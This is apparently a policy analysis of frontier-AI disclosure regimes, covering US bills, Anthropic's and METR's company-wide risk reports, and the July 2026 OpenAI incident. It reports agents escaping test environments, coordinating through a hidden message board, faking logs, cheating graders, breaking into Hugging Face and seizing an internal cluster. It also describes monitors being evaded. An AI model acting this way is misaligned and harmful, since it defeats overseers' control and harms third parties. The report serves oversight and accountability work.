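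The public might learn none of this. The bill requires Cedar to publish regular assessments but not supplemental reports, and it exempts material the department receives under the section from the federal freedom of information law. The favourable March report could stay on Cedar's website, uncorrected, until the next regular assessment, which the verifier must file by September 1. Cedar would not have to publish a transparency report on the model either, because it has not released the model. A short public notice that a supplemental report exists would fix much of this without revealing how the model did it.

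The bill partly answers Bullock's question about inadequate precautions. A company's framework must meet the department's minimum requirements, and the company can be fined for breaching it. If the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. The bill has no express fine for ignoring a recommendation about a serious weakness that is not yet an emergency, though the department could make rules on when correction is compulsory.

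The bill makes a licensed verifier immune from suits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. The main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence, so the scheme relies on the department to detect careless work.

The duty would begin a year after the department first licenses a verifier with room for a client, so it would never begin if no verifier qualified for a licence. A company that becomes covered later would have 90 days to comply. The yearly compliance audit does not depend on licensing and would start a year after enactment.

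### One record or several

Whether a developer would keep one set of disclosures for the whole United States depends on what happens to state law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the goal as a single standard with several enforcers. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue over violations, so a developer would write each document once for both federal and state officials.

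A single record could also contain less information. The laws that Trahan's office said the draft would displace included a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft had no equivalent requirement, so developers would no longer have had to publish those summaries. Bullock thought that replacing state frontier laws with federal ones on the same subjects would be a reasonable trade, but that courts would probably read the draft's wording as displacing more than those laws.

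The July bill is narrower and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, although the word "new" leaves some room to argue that laws already in force would survive.

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill would make federal law a floor and leave in place state laws that protect the public more. The full text has not appeared. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That may be hard to judge when a law is stricter in one respect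 and looser in another.

If the rest of the bill kept its July wording, California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would presumably give way to the federal 72-hour deadline. California's rule on false statements might survive because it covers more than the federal one. A developer would then have one set of documents but two laws governing what it may say about them. If a state later required an additional report, as a federal floor would allow, there would be two sets of documents. An agency could limit the duplication by accepting the federal document and asking only for what is missing, much as New York already does for incident reports.

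None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects them to press for legislation on frontier model safety, but considers its scope and timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

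### A blueprint built around government examiners

Like Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ARI has published a blueprint for federal legislation. It responded to the July bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). ARI's own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it as compute becomes a worse guide to model ability.

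| | June draft | July bill | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of reporting | Company framework and audits; one report per release | The same, plus registration of the company | Company framework and risk reports; a system card for each public release; filings on automated research |
| Timing | At release; audits every six months | At release; internal-use summaries every quarter; yearly audit; assessments at least every six months | At release; risk reports regularly; research filings every quarter and within four business days of a material change |
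| Auditor | Licensed private verifier | Independent auditor; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier | Government examiners, with accredited private verifiers added later |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, plus emergency orders with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day | Government penalties, plus emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |

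The quarterly filings in ARI's plan would cover how far a developer has automated its own AI research and how closely humans oversee that work. Release documents are a poor fit for this subject, because a company could automate most of its research using models it had already released, and no system card would be due at that point. The filings would be confidential, and the public would see only a yearly summary covering all the companies together.

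ARI would also keep system cards and require developers to continue publishing risk reports after a model's release. It treats internal use as deployment, so the safety standards and examinations would apply to models used only by the developer's staff. The public system cards would still cover only released models.

ARI would have government examiners do all the checking at first, because it sees no healthy market in private verifiers today. Some would work like the Federal Reserve staff who continuously supervise the largest banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan drew a similar comparison with banking. Private verifiers could join later, but only the government would judge whether a company's framework was adequate, which avoids the risk that companies will choose lenient verifiers. The plan would also require many skilled officials, who may be hard to recruit, judging by the Commission's few dozen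 safety staff. CAISI's current budget is $15 million a year, according to Trahan's office, and the June draft would have authorised $100 million.

The state laws let a company loosen its framework by publishing a reason, but the blueprint would not let it go below the regulator's minimum standards. The regulator would revise those standards regularly but could never lower the level of protection.

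### Two tracks in the executive branch

The White House has meanwhile acted without legislation. In June 2026, days before the discussion draft came out, President Trump signed an executive order that provides for a voluntary framework for individual models, under which developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Bullock describes a programme led by the National Security Agency to test how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks.

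Early access lets officials run their own tests instead of relying on the company's account. But the access period is tied to a release, so the order does little about a model that a company uses for months before launch or never sells. Early access is also designed to inform the government, so customers would still need the system card.

The limits of this approach soon became clear. On June 12 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock objects that a vulnerability seems to have surprised the government, and that it used powers designed for other purposes, with no proper procedure for the company. Regular company-level reports might have given officials more warning of what Anthropic's models could do, but they could not have disclosed a vulnerability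 the company had not found.

Under the White House Accord of September 2026, which works at the company level, six companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors. Neither has to wait for a launch, so an auditor could examine how a company uses its unreleased models, which the June order would cover only shortly before release. How much anyone else learns will depend on which records the auditor can see, whether the government receives the findings at the same time as the company, and how much of them the company must publish. The FRONTIER Act settles these points in detail for its own verifiers.

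## Periodic company-wide reports by Anthropic and METR

No law yet requires a developer to publish an assessment of all its models together. Anthropic has published two since February 2026, and METR has published one that covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies took part voluntarily in both Anthropic's and METR's reporting and had considerable influence over what the public could read.

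### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. Company-wide reporting under it began with a pilot in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer would act against the company's intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. It rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible, and was published with an internal review and a review by METR.

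Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, effective February 24, 2026, made such reports a regular duty. Anthropic (2026) describes this version as a comprehensive rewrite in the version history on its website. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8 and commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a model.

Each report describes Anthropic's models and actions as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model, plus any model in internal use that Anthropic has judged to pose significantly greater risks, from misaligned behaviour or from automating research, than the models in an earlier report. This always includes any model doing large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic decides which other internal models qualify and may omit the rest. It must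 also send California quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but those are confidential.

Under the policy, Anthropic must use each report to explain its threat models, meaning the specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. For each model in scope, it gives test results and other evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, and describes the safeguards and how well they work. It then rates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic defends going ahead partly by arguing that competitors would impose similar risks anyway, it must also compare its models and safeguards with theirs. If that argument is a major part of the defence, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it.

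Anthropic's policy also requires each report to cover the period since the last one. The report must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards previously reported, decisions to start using a riskier model internally, and any safety goals Anthropic missed.

Between reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis of a single model when it releases one significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also does so when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those earlier models, and it then has 30 days from the finding to publish. If engineers began using a model on March 1 and the company reached its conclusion on April 15, the analysis would be due on May 15, two and a half months after the first use.

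A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, although it thinks missing them would reflect poorly on it. One goal was to build an internal method that could match everything outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty could find when looking for ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on October 6, 2026, ahead of its January 1, 2027 target. Anthropic made that judgement itself by comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

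Outside review of the risk reports is mostly a goal. The policy requires it only when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review. Inside the company, at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, which makes it harder to hide a serious problem behind a redaction. Until July the company promised the unredacted text to all staff with ordinary clearance.

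### Two reports in six months

Anthropic's company-wide reports have alternated with reports on one model.

| Document | Published | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | February 10, 2026 | One model |
| First risk report | February 2026 | The company, 104 pages |
| Alignment risk update on Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | One model |
| Second risk report | August 14, 2026 | The company as of July 15, 186 pages |

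Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first of the company-wide reports, has sections on four dangers: sabotage by AI models inside powerful organisations, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the first three risks as very low, adding "not negligible" for sabotage and known weapons, and the fourth as low with substantial uncertainty. For each danger, it considered both the risk its own models add to what other developers' models already pose and the risk if every developer behaved as it does.

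Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview in April, between the two company-wide reports. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version, gave the full text to an internal team that stress-tests such assessments, and planned to share it with some external reviewers. It asked the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

Anthropic published the August report ten days before its six-month deadline, counted from the day version 3 of the policy took effect. The next report is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic also used the full 30 days the policy allows between a report's coverage date and its publication. It had added this allowance only a week before the August report's coverage date, explaining that staff could not write a thorough report, meant to stay useful for months, while adding last-minute news. That is sensible, but in early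 December 2026 the latest account of the whole company is nearly five months old, and readers have to rely on system cards for the models released since.

Outside reviews have arrived later still. On May 8, METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it additional non-public material. METR found that this section of the February report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low, and it expected Anthropic to change the public report in response. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had already published its analysis of the more capable Mythos Preview.

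METR's *Updates* (2026) lists reviews of two sections of the August report, dated October 20 and November 5. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarized that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. Reviews that take two months or more can improve the next report, but they come too late to affect the decisions described in the report they review.

### What the August report revealed about the company

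The August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses Model 2, which will not have a system card because Anthropic does not plan to release it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company uses the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains but does not intend to sell.

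*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a detailed reading of the August report, gives Model 2's score on a test built from problems that Anthropic's researchers had solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of the rest, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released at the time. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The August report also describes the review Anthropic holds before staff start using a new model, and how it initially limited Model 2 to places with better controls.

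The most serious disclosure concerned the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors' vetting was often too weak to stop even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic later used a model to review the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

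The failure would have fit poorly in a system card because it lasted through several releases and affected a channel that customers never used. The company could have described its customer-facing filters accurately in every card without mentioning the failure.

Anthropic also retroactively raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, because it had not considered the contractors' platforms at the time. Companies can also correct release documents, as OpenAI has done with the Astra card, but a scheduled report that must review the past gives them a regular occasion to do so.

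Another disclosure draws its force from covering several models at once. Anthropic tries to keep the grader that scores a model during training from seeing the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. If the grader sees the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and monitors that read it become less reliable. Anthropic found that it had made this mistake repeatedly, and thezvi's post lists the share of training episodes affected:

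| Model | Share of episodes affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Each figure could have appeared in the card for its model, but together they show that the problem kept coming back. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously believed it had removed almost all sources of the problem.

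thezvi had doubted that periodic reports would be worth much and wrote in August that this had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. The same post is unpersuaded by much of the report's reasoning. Part of the case for a low risk of misalignment is that monitoring would catch a model misbehaving. Anthropic had failed to notice 141,006 cases in its own tests in which a model had unintended access to the internet, until events at OpenAI prompted a search.

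Readers also cannot tell how complete the list of failures is. Anthropic redacted one incident in full. It had asked a copy of Mythos 5, with access to internal messages, documents and code, to check the draft misalignment section for omissions. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model called the section largely faithful but in one place more reassuring than the full record supported. It also argued that Anthropic could have published the redacted incident in a more abstract form. Anthropic printed the review and called the criticisms fair, but kept the redaction. A model's quick review of its own developer is weak assurance, though this one did alert the public that something significant was missing.

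### What the risk reports leave to system cards

In February, Anthropic focused its analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 for all four dangers. For one of them it added Claude Sonnet 4, which was the strongest model with lighter safeguards, and it covered most other models briefly. The policy lets the company analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. This is a reasonable way to assess how dangerous the company's models are overall, since that usually depends on the strongest model, but it gives little help to a business choosing between two weaker ones.

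Anthropic's risk reports omit some subjects entirely. thezvi observed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy no longer has a category for cyberattacks or for radiological and nuclear weapons. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does cover cyberattack skills, so a bank worried about hacking would learn more from the card than from the 186-page report. The omission became awkward in August, when Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi suggested that each risk report list the dangers it does not consider, with a sentence or two of explanation.

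The public knows that Model 2 exists but has much less evidence about it than about any model on sale. Anthropic did not run its full set of pre-release tests on the model. It also said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in ability.

The periodic reports and system cards also depend on each other. Anthropic said in February that its account of what its models can do "often draws heavily on the analyses provided in our system cards", and the September card relies on the August report's argument about misalignment. If Anthropic stopped publishing system cards, it would have to publish most of the test results they contain elsewhere.

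In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says outside bodies should judge developers' arguments that their systems are safe. It adds in a footnote that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so a developer would not need a new one for each release. Anthropic has not tried this in place of its own cards.

### METR's assessment of four companies

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It published the results in May. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot that looks at companies instead of particular models and that METR could repeat at intervals.

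Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report on all four companies.

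METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It grouped six key facts under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation. Means covers what harmful actions the agents could take, motive covers whether they might try, and opportunity covers whether they would succeed against the company's safeguards.

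METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assesses agents' capabilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges such as breaking into METR's own infrastructure, and information from the companies. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

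To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from system cards, private reports by the companies and its own tests. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond what users had allowed to finish them or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

On opportunity, the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so reading their reasoning was likely to expose a plot. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and got past the monitors with modest effort. If Anthropic had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming,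 as it could with a model's reasoning, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

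A system card could not easily support that conclusion, which depends on how a company monitors its agents and on models that staff use before any release, as well as on what one model can do. METR considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at release. But access mattered as much as timing. With information about how the models were built, METR could state a limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier work, and a tester with the same access could do that in a release document too.

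METR relied partly on each company's statement that it had not intentionally trained its models' reasoning to look legible. The August risk report later disclosed that Anthropic had accidentally exposed some reasoning to graders, in Opus 4.6 among other models. The companies' statements may all have been true, but the exposure affects how far monitors can trust the reasoning they read. Repeating the assessment could keep it from going out of date when new information like this is disclosed.

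### The companies' control over METR's report

The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit some evaluations for approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any of their own non-public information, and METR flagged this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR reported no unflagged redactions important to those conclusions, but it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details had been lost. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, partly because its work depends on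 good relations with them.

A company could also withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. The four named companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot know whether a fifth started and left. A company with bad results would have had the most reason to leave, which makes the average picture in any such report look better than it should.

Much of the detail that a customer or regulator would want is missing. METR reported that monitoring systems varied in quality but did not rank the four companies, so someone deciding whether to rely on Google's models cannot tell whether Google's monitoring was better or worse than the others'.

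The main exception is the test of Anthropic's monitors, which an Anthropic employee had proposed separately from the risk assessment. The most specific weakness in METR's summary is thus Anthropic's, because it gave METR's researcher access. Unless other companies accept the same scrutiny, this openness can make a developer look worse than its competitors. OpenAI has since accepted it. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

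METR considers the pilot an excellent step but says it was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose, and it tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026.

### Whether Anthropic's commitments bind it

Anthropic can change its schedule for risk reports and its rules for their contents by amending the policy that contains them. To do so, it must consult the trust, get its board's approval, publish the new text by the day it takes effect, and log the differences. It issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

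Critics object most to the change in version 3. The previous policy committed Anthropic to safeguards that would bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. thezvi argues that little in the new text binds Anthropic, because the company promises a strong argument for safety and also judges whether the argument is strong. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

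In a later revision, made in May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic's August report acknowledges that its models may give such attackers significant help, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the new wording tracks the real danger better. That may be right, and thezvi accepts it as a reasonable main scenario but worries about other routes to a weapon. Still, a threshold that changes as models approach it protects the public less than one the company cannot change.

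Anthropic defends version 3 by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy retains two conditional promises. Once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can show they have contained the risk, it will match them or wait until it can. Both promises depend on detailed knowledge of other companies, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

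Holden Karnofsky, a co-author of the 2025 pilot report, defends version 3 of the policy on different grounds. He thinks the policy exists to push the company to reduce risks, try out practices that others could adopt, and build agreement about the dangers, and that version 3 still does all of this. Anthropic has published both reports on time and met some of its goals early, which gives him some support. But critics worry about what will happen when keeping a promise becomes expensive, and two reports published on time are not enough evidence to resolve that concern.

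The dispute reached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in October 2026, after the company's draft of a federal bill leaked. Nathan Calvin of Encode listed the loss of unilateral commitments in version 3 among his complaints about Anthropic. According to thezvi, Amodei replied with decisions that had required some sacrifice from the company, including its support for SB 53, its strict biological filters, the delay of Mythos, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are good evidence of how Anthropic has behaved, but they do not answer the complaint that its written policy would allow it to behave differently.

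California's law imposes fines for breaking a framework, but Anthropic could probably skip a risk report without breaking that law if it promises the reports only in its voluntary policy. Anthropic handles statutory requirements in separate compliance documents, and Calvin says that the company's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use.

Anthropic's openness about the changes has some value. The company logs each revision with its reasons, and the August report has a section on how the policy had changed since February. Outsiders could criticise the new weapons threshold because Anthropic had shown them both versions. The policy also provides for a third party to check, roughly once a year, whether the company has followed its main procedures.

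### Other developers

When the August report came out, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Since then, no other developer appears to have adopted a regular public report on the risks from all its models. Google, Meta and OpenAI each took part in METR's pilot, so they are willing to give an outsider non-public information about the whole company under some conditions. But METR wrote the pilot report, and none of the three promised to take part again.

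Anthropic also published a company-wide *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and intends to publish such a report every year. It measures the company's progress towards the goals in its charter, from AI safety to sharing AI's benefits, and includes a commentary by the trust. Readers who want an assessment of catastrophic risk still need the risk reports.

Anthropic disclosed the failures in the August report partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. A company that found one would have no regular public document in which to report it unless it was also releasing a model.

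## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and models that were never released

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so OpenAI never had to publish a system card for it. Any information about the model that governments or the public were entitled to had to come from another kind of disclosure.

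### How the agents got out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to training runs that began in May and June for several research models, one of which it calls Internal Model 1. In many of the exercises the agents had no permission to go online or contact each other, but they found ways to do both. They left messages for one another, including advice on reaching the internet, in a software service they all used. By July 4 they had overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI's security team closed one of their routes and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The tests then resumed.

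The agents had a new message board by July 8. They were taking a hacking test with 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models at full strength. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems, and between July 10 and 12 they took control of servers at Hugging Face. Most of them had already got the right answers by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check their method. The attack could not have raised their scores because the grader did not check the method.

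GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that was already commercially available, played a smaller part. Agents running on it repeated one of the break-ins and copied private test data to a public page. From July 13 to 19, other agents attacked OpenAI's own systems and eventually gained administrator control of a research cluster.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, that it connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and that it publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

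### What OpenAI, METR and California have said

OpenAI (2026) first called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", but by late August was calling it a "warning shot". It blamed training that had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, tests that gave agents no safe way to give up, and agents that took on one another's goals. It also admitted that in late May one of its teams had seen some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

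Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research published a separate investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on August 26. They found that about 1,200 agents had come across the board and about 700 had joined the attack, some giving up their own results for the group. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records because reading them by hand would have taken far too long. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

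OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The site says they studied the period from June 26 to July 13, while The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes a single week. Either way, METR did not cover the warning signs of late May or most of the attack on OpenAI's own computers.

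California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes a much harsher view. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it, which is hard to reconcile with the company's account of its July 19 alert.

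The most striking figure in the complaint came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. On July 28, OpenAI had told the public about "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed credentials on other services. The two counts may measure different things, and OpenAI was still searching its records in July, but the July statement gave readers little reason to expect a figure like 80.

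### Whether California's definition covered the attack

The attack caused none of the harm that SB 53 normally requires before a developer must report an incident. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the state's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The clause on models that deceive their developer, which requires no harm, is a closer call. There was a lot of deception. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

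The clause makes an exception for behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were taking a test, but OpenAI had designed it to elicit their skill at breaking into assigned software, not to see whether they would evade the company's own controls. Some of the earlier evasion happened in training runs, which were not evaluations. The exception also does not apply to the other three parts of the definition that the California Legislature enacted.

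It is harder to determine whether the deception showed a higher catastrophic risk, as the clause requires. The act names unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control as two ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and the agents did both. But the act provides no scale for judging whether their conduct showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

It is also unclear whether Internal Model 1 was a frontier model. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not establish that it took more than 10^26 operations to train. If it took fewer, it was not a frontier model and no report was required, regardless of its behavior.

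If the model was above the threshold, the case for reporting seems at least as strong as the case against. Snow gave his opinion sixteen days before METR published its evidence of concealment. A spokesperson for his office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it does not address the deception clause.

Hugging Face could also have reported the incident, because the act's incident section, which CounselStack reproduces, lets members of the public file reports. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

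### What each regime would have produced

Only California's law and the EU's rules applied in July 2026. The table assumes that the other laws and proposals were also fully in force, that OpenAI had adopted Anthropic's reporting policy, and that deadlines ran from July 20, when OpenAI says it linked its agents to Hugging Face.

| Regime | What would have been due on the attack | Who would have read it |
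|---|---|---|
| California | An incident report by August 4, if the deception clause applied | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York and Illinois | An incident report by July 23, if it met their definitions | The state agency, and in Illinois the Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | An incident report by July 25, if this was a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office |
| June federal draft | Probably nothing, because its definition left out deception | Nobody |
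| FRONTIER Act | An incident report by July 23, if the deception clause applied; a verifier's supplemental report if an earlier finding no longer held | Commerce Department |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | An entry in the next regular report, or earlier notice of a major decision | Depends on the law |
| ARI's blueprint | Examination by officials, if testing counts as internal use | The regulator |
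| Anthropic's policy | An analysis within 30 days of judging the model significantly riskier than earlier ones, and an account in the next risk report | Anyone, with redactions |
| METR's pilot, if repeated | A finding in the next joint report | Anyone, once the companies had cleared their own information |

None of these would have required a release document for Internal Model 1. The EU would have come closest, through the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI sells Sol in Europe and the attack undermined the argument that Sol is safe, the company would have had to update its Model Report on Sol. It could have described Internal Model 1 there, though normally only the AI Office would see the report.

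California's quarterly summaries might also have mentioned Internal Model 1, but only if OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risk from its "internal use". The act does not define that phrase, which plainly covers a model that engineers use to write code but may not cover one they are only training and testing. The attack came from a model at that earlier stage, which rules about release do not cover and rules about internal use may not cover either.

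The public learned more about the incident, and sooner, than any of the laws would have ensured. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. On August 26, METR published a 91-page report and OpenAI published a 38-page technical report. All of these disclosures were voluntary. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told The Indian Express that he could not be sure the attack was unprecedented, because companies do not have to report such incidents.

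The attack became public quickly because its victim noticed it and disclosed it. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own cluster had no outside victim, and many losses of control during testing wouldn't have one either. Confidential reports to an agency would help most with incidents like these, provided the legal definition covered them.

But OpenAI could only have reported what it understood at the time. A company-wide report written at the end of June would probably have left out the message board, because the people with the authority to describe it did not know it mattered. Requiring the company to collect such observations from every team might have helped, since one team knew the crucial fact about six weeks before the attack.

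### The lawsuits of November 2026

Bonta's complaint rests on two California laws that are not specific to AI. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and let agents access other people's systems without permission. The second is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. He wants the court to order changes, impose penalties, and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

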